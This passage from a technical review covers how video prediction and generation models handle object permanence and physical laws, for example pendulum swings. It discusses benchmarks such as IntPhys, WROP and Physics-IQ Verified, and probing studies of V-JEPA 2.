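|---|---|---|---|
| None (released network) | 0.17 or less | 0.03 | 84.2 |
| Hidden box interiors | 1.00 | – | 93.3 |
| Objects move normally | 0.30 or less | 0.88 | 94.3 |
| Nothing moves | 0.30 or less | 0.18 | 93.8 |
| Objects jump at random | 0.30 or less | 0.58 | 88.7 |

Containment cannot explain the gain, because the predictor improved just as much without learning it. The network trained on motionless clips did almost as well on IntPhys as the one trained on normal motion, yet it usually lost track of a moving ball. Even training on clips in which no object stayed in place from one frame to the next added 4.5 points, perhaps because it made the network more familiar with simple computer-drawn scenes.

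The order also depends on how the researchers calculate surprise. With a fixed context of two frames, normal motion and no motion scored about the same. When they took the lowest surprise across several context lengths, normal motion led by almost 3 points, and no motion did no better than random jumps. However, their version of the second method gave the released ViT-H only 70.0 per cent, well below published scores for V-JEPA models, so the disagreement may come partly from their implementation. On the harder IntPhys 2, training on containers made no difference.

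Xie and Alanwar tested only V-JEPA 2, so their experiments do not overturn the original V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys. They do show that a network can gain ten points on IntPhys without becoming better at keeping a ball in a box. ViT-H was the only size that kept a moving ball when most of the surroundings were missing, which may help explain its IntPhys score, because IntPhys hides future frames completely and leaves no background from the same moment to copy. ViT-H was also the only size that did well on IntPhys before extra training, when ViT-L scored 61.4 per cent and ViT-g 54.2. With only three networks, the link between the two results could easily be a coincidence.

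Training on real video also changed what the predictor kept, and the change depended on the masks. A tube mask hides the same patch in every frame, as in V-JEPA 2's own pretraining. A partial mask hides a patch only from some moment onwards. The table shows the results after the researchers trained ViT-L for another 16,000 steps. For the last column, they added a third version of each clip, in which the ball stops where it was last visible, and recorded which version was nearest to the prediction.

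| Further training | Moving ball after 0.80 s | Stationary ball after 1.07 s | Nearest version at 0.80 s: moving / stopped / gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.97 |
| Tube masks, people and robots handling objects | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.37 / 0.18 |
| Tube masks, internet-style video | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.17 / 0.12 |
| Mixture that includes partial masks | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.82 / 0.08 |

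With tube masks, the network mostly learned to keep a moving ball going but still lost a stationary one. With the mixture, it learned to freeze the ball in place, so it did not learn both kinds of permanence with either masking method. The type of mask alone does not explain these results, because the released network had also trained with tube masks and lost the moving ball. The researchers changed the clips, the share of each frame they hid and other settings at the same time, so they cannot say which change made the difference. On simple synthetic clips, the network learned to keep a moving ball for at least 1.3 seconds with every kind of mask they tried.

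The researchers also added an artificial coin to videos of a real open palm that then closed. Once the hand had closed, a probe on the encoder's representation identified whether it held a coin with only 56 to 59 per cent accuracy. Training the predictor alone taught it to predict a coin in any hand that had recently held one, even if someone had taken the coin away before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well fixed this on eight new clips and mostly fixed it on four more from two people who were not in the training data. But the IntPhys score fell to about 30 per cent, well below chance.

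### Pixels, tokens and magic tricks

Xie and Alanwar adapted their test to two other kinds of network. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, retained almost nothing. Its large version retained the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and its base versions did not retain it.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts a compressed code for the next stretch of video and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The researchers used clips in which a box closes over a ball and later opens, and subtracted the log-probability of an empty box from that of a ball. They then subtracted the same difference for clips in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed. A positive result means that the model gave the ball a higher probability, relative to an empty box, when the box had closed over it. For a stationary box, the result was +20.7 after 1.07 seconds and +18.7 after 2.13 seconds. For a moving box,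 it was −2.7 and −10.3.

This comparison is needed because Cosmos apparently predicted that a ball would appear somewhere in the scene, wherever it had gone. That would explain why the moving box scored +20.1 compared with clips that had never contained a ball, a result that could be mistaken for evidence of memory. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos train on very different tasks, but neither predicts that a ball will stay inside a moving box.

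The study began with filmed magic tricks, which show seemingly impossible events that people had already rated for surprise. Across three collections, V-JEPA 2's prediction error tracked the amount of motion in the picture, not the moments viewers found surprising. This result provides little evidence about object permanence in particular. In the collection with 99 rated moments, only three fell within a second of a detectable reopening of a closed hand, so viewers were usually reacting to something else.

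### Asking a generator to finish the scene

Researchers can see what a video generator predicts by having it continue a clip. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* to build WROP, a benchmark of 150 animated tasks with two questions each. Ninety tasks test permanence with moving objects that pass behind something, fixed arrangements that a screen covers, and containers. The other 60 test solidity with barriers, falls and collisions. One task resembles the pendulum from the start of this report, with a post in front of the lowest point of the swing.

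Each model receives 2.5 seconds of video in most tasks, along with a text prompt, and generates what happens next. Twenty people then compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them. They chose the better clip, or called the two about equal, on the basis of the prompt, natural motion and permanence together. The researchers converted the 361 judgements into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which the probability that raters prefer model A to model B is

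1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The average rating is 1,500.

| Model | How it uses the clip | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Regenerates the event | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | Regenerates the event | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues from the last frames | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Regenerates the event | 1,650 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Repaints the clip | 1,518 |
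| Grok Imagine | Continues from the last frames | 1,457 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues from the last frames | 1,248 |

These are seven of the 14 models. The top four are too close to rank with confidence. Seven of the 14 redraw the clip they receive frame by frame, so they cannot show what happens after it ends. Their lower ratings may reflect this limitation more than a failure to track hidden objects. The ratings also depend on general realism as well as object permanence, and each model took part in only 50 to 52 comparisons.

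Zhang and colleagues made their own model, PWM-WROP, by fine-tuning NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 tasks. Its lead over Grok Imagine, the next-best model that continues a clip, means that raters would prefer it about 78 per cent of the time. It ranked first for fixed arrangements behind a screen, third for both moving objects and containers, and eighth for collisions.

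It is unclear how much of this came from the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in design, and they did not include Cosmos3-Nano in the ranking, so there is no score from before the fine-tuning. The exam also uses new examples of tasks on which PWM-WROP had trained, so it does not test whether the model learned a general expectation about hidden objects.

Some individual failures are easier to interpret than the ratings. In one task, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes half a turn. In PWM-WROP's video, the cup that had moved to the back lifted to reveal the ball. Seedance 2.5's video showed the turntable rotating correctly, but the ball appeared under the cup now at the front. The ball had persisted but had not moved with its cup. Cosmos similarly did better with a box that stayed put than with one that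 moved. In another task, three balls entered parallel tunnels, and Gemini Omni Flash's video showed four coming out.

### When the camera turns away

Interactive world models let a user steer the camera through a generated scene, so objects often leave the picture and return. Object permanence in this setting also requires the model to account for changes that happen out of sight. A burning candle, for example, should be shorter when the camera comes back to it.

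*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests models on 225 tasks in which a process starts and then goes out of view because the camera turns away, someone puts cardboard in front of it, or the lights go off. A model succeeds if the process continues while out of view, obeys physics and leaves the rest of the scene intact. Veo 3 succeeded in 8.7 per cent of cases, Sora 2 Pro in 8.1 per cent and the interactive model Genie 3 in none. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro could usually continue a process that stayed in view. In a comparison averaged over the two models, the process advanced in 84.6 per cent of clips when it stayed visible and in 17.4 per cent when something hid it.

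Models with camera control tended to freeze the scene. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data often includes videos of a camera moving through a rendered scene where nothing else moves. VMem, a model with an added memory, accurately reproduced the original view, but this is wrong for a burning match, which should have kept burning while out of sight.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models. If a cat was about to jump on a bed when the camera turned away, it was often still on the floor when the camera returned. The models did worse when an object changed in place, such as by tipping over, than when it moved to a new position. A larger version of the model Wan scored slightly lower than a smaller one on the state of returning objects, 0.62 against 0.66. But the object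 returned clearly enough to judge in fewer than a fifth of either version's clips, so the difference may mean little.

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It scored nine models separately on keeping static things the same and on continuing events out of view. HY-WorldPlay led on every static measure but scored only 0.294 on events. LingBot-World scored 0.808 on events, although in Ma and colleagues' test, processes under the same model had advanced only 3.4 per cent of the time.

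An event that never visibly starts scores zero, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7 per cent of events. It must therefore have averaged about 0.93 on the events it did start, so its low score mostly reflects a failure to follow instructions. LingBot-World's high score may be inflated, because an event is easier to continue when the object stays in view. Lu and colleagues found that the model often kept the object on screen despite the camera command, and that the object clearly disappeared and returned in only about 6 per cent of clips.

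Another weakness is that these benchmarks rely largely on AI models that judge the finished video by answering questions about it. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a judge can rate whether an object's return looks natural, but cannot verify where the object should have moved while out of view. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with 360 reference clips that show how each object had actually changed by the time it reappeared. None of the ten models tested on it reliably kept track of hidden objects.

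Models reproduce even static scenes less accurately after repeated visits. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the camera turned away and back three times, and the average score for objects' appearance fell by 0.229 between the first return and the third. Some of this decline comes from the camera ending up in slightly the wrong place, and some from models building on their own earlier mistakes. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reduced both problems by giving six models the same correct footage up to the moment of return. It also tested views from new positions, which a model cannot produce by replaying an old frame. These were generally harder than returning to a view the model had already received.

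## Physical laws, as equations and as behaviour

A network can recover a physical law in two senses. It can lead researchers to an equation, such as d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ for the pendulum, or it can produce motion that obeys the law in conditions its training did not cover. A video generator might swing a pendulum correctly from any height even if nobody can find an equation inside it. A formula fitted to swings of up to 10 degrees might lack the sine and therefore fail at 90 degrees.

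Researchers can check an equation by comparing it with the known law, allowing for a change of variables. To check behaviour, they must measure the generated motion under new conditions and compare it with both the true law and any simpler rule that would fit the training data. For a pendulum, one such rule is the linear −(g/L)θ, which is almost exact for small swings.

### From distorted video to a formula

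Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, derived formulas from pixels. They simulated a rocket moving across a fixed background under one of five laws: no force, uniform gravity, a magnetic field, and two forces that pull towards a centre, one proportional to distance and the other to its cube. For each law they made 100 to 150 clips of about 30 frames, and shrank the frames to 64 by 64 pixels.

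An encoder turned each frame into a few latent numbers, z, and a decoder turned these back into the frame. A third network, U, predicted each z from the previous two, because a single position does not reveal velocity. As with state variables, any smooth relabelling of z would predict the frames equally well, and most relabellings make the law of motion needlessly complicated. The training therefore minimised

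L = L_recon + αL_pred + βL_nl + γL_acc

where α, β and γ are weights. The first two terms are the errors in the reconstructed frames and in the predicted latent numbers. L_nl measures how much the slopes of U change from place to place, so it is zero if U is linear. L_acc measures how far U departs from 2z_(i−1) − z_(i−2), the rule for motion at constant velocity.

The third term removes distortion. Suppose a rocket moves steadily through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a warped lens shows it at the squares of those positions, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The constant-velocity rule predicts 2 × 9 − 4 = 14 for the last position instead of 16. The size of the error depends on the rocket's speed, so no linear rule works for every clip. If the encoder takes the square root, the constant-velocity rule works for every clip and L_nl falls to zero. The encoder can undo the distortion because the loss does not penalise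 complicated encoders.

Udrescu and Tegmark's network at first reduced its prediction error by shrinking all the latent numbers towards a point, until they divided the error by the distance moved in one step. With only two latent numbers, the map of positions also often came out folded, and training could not unfold it without pushing one trajectory through another. A d-dimensional surface provably cannot be knotted in more than 3(1 + d)/2 dimensions, which is 4.5 for a two-dimensional surface. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore trained with five latent numbers and afterwards kept the two directions that held more than 90 per cent of the variation.

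To get equations, they fitted smooth curves to the latent trajectories, calculated velocities and accelerations, and ran AI Feynman, a program that searches for short formulas that fit the data. The coordinates could still be shifted, rotated or stretched without making the laws less linear. The researchers chose the one set of coordinates that made all five equations shortest in total, so that, for example, they got d²x/dt² = −x rather than 2.236 − x. A dot marks a rate of change in the results:

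| Motion | Horizontal acceleration | Vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity | −1 | −1 |
| Magnetic field | ẏ/3 | −ẋ/3 |
| Pull proportional to distance | −4x/9 | −y/9 |
| Pull growing with its cube | −0.0000073(x² + y²)x | −0.0000073(x² + y²)y |

These are the laws that generated the videos, apart from the choice of units and a small error in the last constant. The method also recovered an undistorted space from 3,000 warped frames of the magnetic case, and ignored up to ten smaller rockets added to each frame as noise.

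This is a strong result in the first sense of recovering a law, and a correct formula also covers speeds and positions that nobody filmed. But the scenes had only one relevant object, and the method assumed a second-order law. It also favoured linear laws, and four of the five laws are linear. For the fifth, the researchers had to try 14 penalty strengths to find how much they could simplify the equation before accuracy suffered. If a pendulum were filmed only up to 10 degrees, the method would probably select the linear rule over the sine because of the same preference.

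### Constants in a known equation

Researchers can make the task much easier by supplying the form of the equation and learning only its constants. Jaques, Burke and Hospedales did this in *Physics-as-Inverse-Graphics* (2019). An encoder locates the objects in the first frames, a simulator containing the given equation predicts their later positions, and a decoder draws them there. Training backpropagates the error in the drawn frames through the simulator to adjust the encoder and the unknown constants, such as the stiffness of a spring.

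For the 1 m pendulum, the unknown constant is g/L, which is 9.81. If the simulator starts with 8, its period is 2.22 seconds instead of 2.01, and after five seconds the drawn bob is a quarter of a cycle behind the real one. Training reduces that error by raising the constant. It cannot find g and L separately from timing alone, because a 2 m pendulum under twice the gravity would swing identically. Training also cannot add a term missing from the equation, so if the real pendulum has friction and the equation doesn't, the simulated swing never dies down, even with the best constant.

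Castañeda Garcia, Warchocki and colleagues introduced a newer way to estimate such constants without labels in *Learning physics from video* (2025). *Pixel2Phys* (2026) returns to the harder task of finding the variables and the equation together. It looks for an equation of the form dz/dt = f(z), choosing the terms of f from a library of candidates such as polynomials and trigonometric functions. It can find the sine in the pendulum's equation only if the library includes one. As the paper states the problem, the encoder takes one frame at a time, so it would miss a pendulum's velocity.

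### Copying the nearest training case

Researchers can't read an equation off a video generator, so they test its behaviour. Kang, Yue and colleagues reported the best-known negative result in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained diffusion models on simulated two-dimensional videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws, then gave the models opening frames and measured the motion in the video they generated.

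The models were accurate for conditions within the training range. Larger models and more data helped with new combinations of familiar elements, but not with conditions outside that range, where the generated motion resembled the nearest training case. For example, suppose a model trained on balls moving at 1 to 4 m/s receives frames of a ball moving at 6 m/s. If it had learned the law of inertia, it would keep the ball at 6 m/s, but if it copied the nearest training case, it would slow the ball to about 4 m/s.

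The models tended to match the nearest case by colour first, then size, then speed and finally shape, although colour has no effect on how a ball moves. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* cites this study and a 2026 one by Huberman and colleagues as evidence that scaling alone does not let video diffusion models extrapolate basic mechanics.

Released generators are harder to test for the same behaviour because they often fail to produce a measurable clip. *PhysWeep* (2026) attempted this test by requesting physical values inside and outside a chosen range. In 110 attempts at pendulum settings outside the range, the generator LTX-Video produced one clip that passed the study's checks.

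However, models trained from scratch can handle some new situations. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate video model on each of eight simulated tasks, with the actions as input, and then tested it with one aspect of the scene changed. The table gives the squared error on moving pixels, in thousandths.

| Task | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
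| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Two-jointed arm | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Moving a cloth | Size of cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Seven-jointed robot arm | Goal region | 13.5 | 53.8 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that their model generalises well in simple scenes with few moving parts. The cube results fit this conclusion, although adding more cubes creates a new combination of familiar objects rather than a new physical regime. The rope results fit less well, because the error rose fivefold even though the pusher moves in only two directions. When the amount of water in a pouring task changed, the model sometimes made part of the water disappear.

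### Scores on real experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, used footage of real events instead of simulated shapes. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios from mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, giving 396 clips of 8 seconds. A video generator receives either the first 3 seconds of a clip or only the last frame of those 3 seconds, usually with a written description, and produces the remaining 5 seconds.

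Four measures compare the generated video with the real clip: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and the squared pixel error. Scores are scaled so that a generator would get 100 per cent if its video matched the first real take as closely as the second real take does. The best model in 2025 scored 29.5 per cent, and models' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

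Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, then found problems in more than half the test clips. Of 198 clips, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and calculated the score for each clip separately:

score = ¼ [ v₁/r₁ + v₂/r₂ + v₃/r₃ + r_e/v_e ]

Here v₁ to v₃ are the overlaps between generated and real motion, r₁ to r₃ are the overlaps between the two real takes, and v_e and r_e are the corresponding pixel errors. No fraction may exceed 1. Suppose the real takes overlap by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 with a pixel error of 0.002, and the generated clip overlaps by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 with an error of 0.008. The fractions are 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the score is their mean, 37.5 per cent. Because the score averages these fractions, 50 per cent does not mean that half the events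 came out right.

The changes altered the ranking of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. Wan 2.2, a widely used open generator, scored 38.3 per cent on the original version in *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) but 32.2 per cent on the new one. Some of the new descriptions also reveal part of the outcome. In one scenario, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original description did not specify the ball's speed, and in one generated video the ball stopped before reaching the duck. The new description specifies that the ball hits the duck.

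The table gives recent scores on the verified version, for generators that receive a single frame. The scores come from *K2V* (2026), *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) and *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026).

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| K2V, using Wan 2.2 | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 large | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
| Wan 2.2 alone | 32.2 |
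| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

StrucPhysVideo led a comparison of 17 models in September 2026, but by November several systems had passed it. The top-scoring system, K2V, uses a planner to specify what the scene should look like at chosen moments and a video generator, Wan, to fill in the motion between them. Training on the experiments used in the test also raises scores a great deal. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, a version of Cosmos that scored 30.7 per cent reached 41.3 per cent on the left and right camera views after ordinary training on the centre views of the same 66 experiments.

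Upadhyay and colleagues measured gravitational acceleration in videos by tracking falling objects. Their method gave 9.78 m/s² for real free fall. When Cosmos 2.5 continued simulated free-fall clips, the acceleration averaged 10.5 m/s², but with a standard deviation of 3.9 between clips. Generators that start from one frame did much worse, with 5.8 m/s² for Kling 3.0 and 1.2 for both Runway Gen-4.5 and a small version of Wan 2.2.

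The lack of velocity information in a single frame does not explain these numbers, because gravity accelerates an object equally whatever its speed. But an object that the generator leaves hanging in the air would bring the average close to zero. The generator could leave it there because it has no usable law of gravity, or because it has not inferred from the image that the object is free to fall.

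One way to improve such results is to put the law into the training. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, penalised a generator whenever the apparent velocity, φ, failed to change at a steady rate:

‖φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)‖²

Any constant acceleration, including zero, satisfies this rule, and so does an object that vanishes. A second term therefore compares the generated objects' appearance with simulated footage. Le and colleagues report better motion, even at new heights, speeds and levels of friction. But they supplied the rule of constant acceleration, so their result cannot show whether a network would learn it from video alone.

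### A hanging lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested this with a lamp hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes. The lamp's angle θ follows the pendulum equation with a little friction and a push from the moving ceiling:

d²θ/dt² + 2ζω dθ/dt + ω² sin θ = −(1/L)(d²u/dt²) cos θ

Here u is the ceiling's sideways position, ω² = g/L, and the damping ratio ζ is 0.005. L is an equivalent length that accounts for how the lamp's mass is spread out.

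The researchers took six image-to-video generators that had been trained on large video collections and trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips. The clips showed lamps of eight shapes and five lengths, from 0.81 to 1.51 m, under shaking derived from 91 earthquake records. Each model received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and numbers giving the ceiling's position and the lamp's dimensions. It trained only on its usual task of removing noise from video, and the loss did not include the equation. Each model generated 12-second clips 2 seconds at a time, using the last 2 seconds it had generated as input for the next.

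Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, Wan's average horizontal error in unseen cases was 18.7 mm, slightly less than one pixel. Wan also responded to shaking that no training clip contained. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through, its lamp followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

Most of the swings were small enough for a linear pendulum to follow closely, so small errors do not show which law a model has learned. To find out, Li and colleagues designed three tests, each depending on a higher power of the swing angle than the one before.

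The first test, resonance, depends on the angle itself. A lamp follows a slowly moving ceiling, swings widely when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency, and hardly moves when the shaking is much faster. All six models reproduced this behaviour, and their responses at resonance were within 6 per cent of the true value.

The second is the arc, which depends on the square of the angle. The ceiling moves only sideways, but a lamp on a rigid rod must also rise as it swings out. At 30 degrees, a lamp on a 1 m rod has moved 50 cm sideways and 13 cm up. All six models except SANA kept the lamp near its circle.

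The third is the lengthening of the period. Gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ. At 60 degrees, the pull is 17 per cent weaker than a linear law would make it, so the lamp takes longer to return. The exact period is

T(θ₀) = (2T₀/π) K(sin(θ₀/2)) = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where T₀ is the period of very small swings and K is a standard function, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. For a lamp with an equivalent length of 1 m, this gives 2.01 seconds at 10 degrees and 2.15 seconds at 60, an increase of 7.1 per cent. A linear pendulum takes 2.01 seconds at every angle. Over a 12-second clip started at 60 degrees, it would get 0.4 of a swing ahead of the real lamp, almost to the opposite side.

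Li and colleagues released the lamp from various angles with the ceiling still, so that no shaking could impose a period. They measured how much each model's period lengthened at larger angles, as a fraction, η, of the true lengthening. A model whose period grew by 5 per cent instead of the true 7.1 per cent would have an η of 0.70, and a linear pendulum has one of zero. The models first received 2 seconds of a true swing that ended at the release point. Five of the six then lengthened the period at both 45 and 60 degrees in every repeat, with a median η between 0.60 and 1.32.

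The models could have been copying the period from those 2 seconds. To check, the researchers replaced them with a swing from a linear pendulum that ended in the same frame. Copying would have eliminated the lengthening, but η fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

The result is surprising because the training clips contained little evidence of the effect. The correction for nonlinear motion made up 0.74 per cent of the squared displacement of the swing, and only 1 per cent of the 2-second training segments went beyond 45 degrees. But the test was fairly loose. A model passed if its typical result was closer to the true law than to the simpler approximation, so a model that produced 60 per cent of the lengthening passed, as did one that got it almost exactly right.

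### Law, state and what passes between segments

The models diverged when Li and colleagues took away the 2 seconds of history and showed them only a picture of the lamp at its release point:

| Model | Horizontal error (mm) | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, given 2 s of swing | Longer period, given one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In three of four repeats |
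| Hunyuan | 22.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosmos | 24.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA | 62.0 | Yes | No | No | No |

When the lamp started at 60 degrees, Hunyuan and Helios left it frozen there. Other models made the swing too small or gave it the wrong period. From 10 or 20 degrees, close to the hanging position in which every training clip began, all six models nearly always produced a swing.

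An equation of motion predicts motion only when given a starting angle and velocity. Hunyuan produced the right motion when a short clip supplied both, so it had learned something that works like the law. But it could not infer from one unfamiliar picture that the lamp was at rest and about to fall. Training may have encouraged this failure, since every clip began with the lamp hanging still until the ceiling moved. A model that had learned to expect stillness after any first frame would keep the lamp still wherever it was.

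Scores on Physics-IQ Verified also suggest that the starting state matters. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, Cosmos 3 Super scored 42.7 per cent when given one frame and 48.0 per cent when given a clip, and Magi-1 rose from 30.2 to 48.4 per cent. MiniMax H3 scored slightly lower with a clip.

Once a model has the state, it must also carry it forward. In Li and colleagues' rollouts, each new 2-second segment received the lamp's position and velocity only through the frames of the previous segment. Replacing those frames with true ones removed 61 to 76 per cent of the horizontal error in later segments. Freezing the history at its last frame, which left the position correct but removed the motion, increased errors about tenfold. When models kept fewer new frames before starting the next segment, the lamp in Wan's videos lost energy up to twice as fast, although its period still lengthened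 correctly with the angle.

A bad video can result from a missing law, a wrong starting state or a poor handover between segments, and a single score for the whole clip does not show which.

### Do the 2024 and 2026 results conflict?

Kang and colleagues found that models copied the nearest training case, while Li and colleagues found that models followed the law. Li and colleagues' test of the period does not contradict Kang and colleagues' result, because the training clips included a few swings beyond 45 degrees. Lamp length allows a better comparison, because Li and colleagues tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 m, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 m. A model that copied the nearest case would give the longest lamp a period of 2.47 seconds instead of the correct 2.66.

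The researchers calculated the length that best fit each generated swing. For Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, this length always fell outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away. The swing still matched the lamp in the picture when the models were given the wrong numerical length, so they were not relying only on that number.

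Pretraining probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator on the same clips. Both had about half Wan's error on ordinary cases and lengthened the period when given 2 seconds of history, but only 14 to 18 of their 36 fitted lengths went beyond the training range. In scenes with three lamps, they merged the lamps into one in the centre, the layout of every training clip. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate, and Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing at close to the right rate.

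The pretrained models had already been trained on huge amounts of video, which may well include lamps and pendulums of many lengths, so it is less certain what counts as "outside the training range". They could not produce a proper swing before the extra training, but they may have needed only a little of it to use what they had already learned. Kang and colleagues controlled all of their models' training data, so their study is a cleaner test of whether a network can find a law from a limited set of examples. Also, 17 per cent beyond the range is not very far, and the 2026 study does not show what would happen with a lamp 5 m long.

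The kind of motion also matters. Kang and colleagues' videos included collisions, whereas a lamp swings smoothly and shows the same law in every cycle. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks from edge to edge on a shaking floor, it reproduced the rocking, including the longer period of wider rocks. But each time the generated block struck the floor, it lost only 31% as much speed as it should have.

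## What the internal states of video models encode

Li and colleagues' generators produced videos of a lamp swinging almost as the pendulum equation requires, but the videos do not show how the networks compute the motion. A network might work like a physics engine, the part of a video game that moves objects. An engine stores a few numbers for each object, such as position and velocity, and uses the same numbers to move the object and to check for collisions. A network could instead spread this information over hundreds of internal numbers and hold it in a different form for each task. Psychologists debate a similar question about how people judge physical events.

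| Test | Compact, reusable variables | Spread-out, task-specific information |
|---|---|---|
| Probe each layer for velocity and acceleration | Velocity becomes readable first, and the network derives acceleration from it | Either can become readable first |
| Compare where probes find direction of motion and where they find plausibility | The two overlap, because judging an event uses direction | The two are unrelated |
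| Delete what a probe found, then train another | New probes soon fail | Dozens of new probes succeed |
| Change the direction of motion inside the network | Editing a few numbers is enough | It takes coordinated changes to many numbers |

Joseph and colleagues ran all four kinds of test on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 and concluded that the right-hand column describes these networks better. Some of their measurements support this more strongly than others.

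### A transition a third of the way through

Both encoders are stacks of layers, and the smallest V-JEPA 2 has 24. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the output of each layer to sort IntPhys clips into possible and impossible. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for the first third of the layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle of the network and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably. Probes that detected shuffled frames also improved sharply at this depth, while probes that counted objects or classified still images did not. The jump therefore seems to involve following events over time.

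The researchers simulated a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds, and another accelerating from rest, to find out which quantities become readable. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from the transition onwards. Information about direction was tied to particular places in the frame before the transition, but afterwards a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

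Joseph and colleagues took the early result for acceleration as evidence that the network does not derive it from velocity, but their clips cannot show this. Every accelerating ball started from rest and moved for two thirds of a second, so its average speed was always one third of its acceleration. A ball accelerating at 6 m/s², for example, averaged 2 m/s. A probe that detected only average speed would therefore have predicted acceleration perfectly.

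### Direction and plausibility

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in latent space. The researchers trained a probe to predict a quantity, removed the part of the representation along the probe's direction, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until the probes failed. Together, the directions span a subspace that contains the information linear probes can recover about that quantity.

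At the eighth layer of the smallest V-JEPA 2, which has 1,024 latent numbers, the subspace for direction had 136 dimensions and the one for plausibility had 15. The share of the plausibility subspace B that lies within the direction subspace A is

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / dim(B)

where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular arrows of length 1 that span each subspace, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if B lies entirely inside A and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of these sizes would overlap by 136/1,024, or 0.133 on average. The measured overlap was 0.129.

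Joseph and colleagues concluded that the network does not reuse direction when it registers an impossible event. The overlap shows that the two kinds of probe read different combinations of numbers, but the network could still calculate one quantity from the other. A physics engine, for example, would store the result of a collision check separately from the velocities used in the check.

They also removed attention between nearby blocks of video in the layers around the transition, then ran the probes again. Attention is the operation through which each block takes in information from other blocks.

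| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | Still images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 blocks away in the picture | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 blocks away in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 3 blocks away in the picture and 1 in time | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Performance fell much more on both motion tasks than on image classification, which supports the researchers' view that the two tasks depend on shared local processing. But removing attention across time reduced plausibility to chance and left direction fairly readable, while the combined removal nearly erased direction and left plausibility above chance.

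### How many dimensions it takes to change direction

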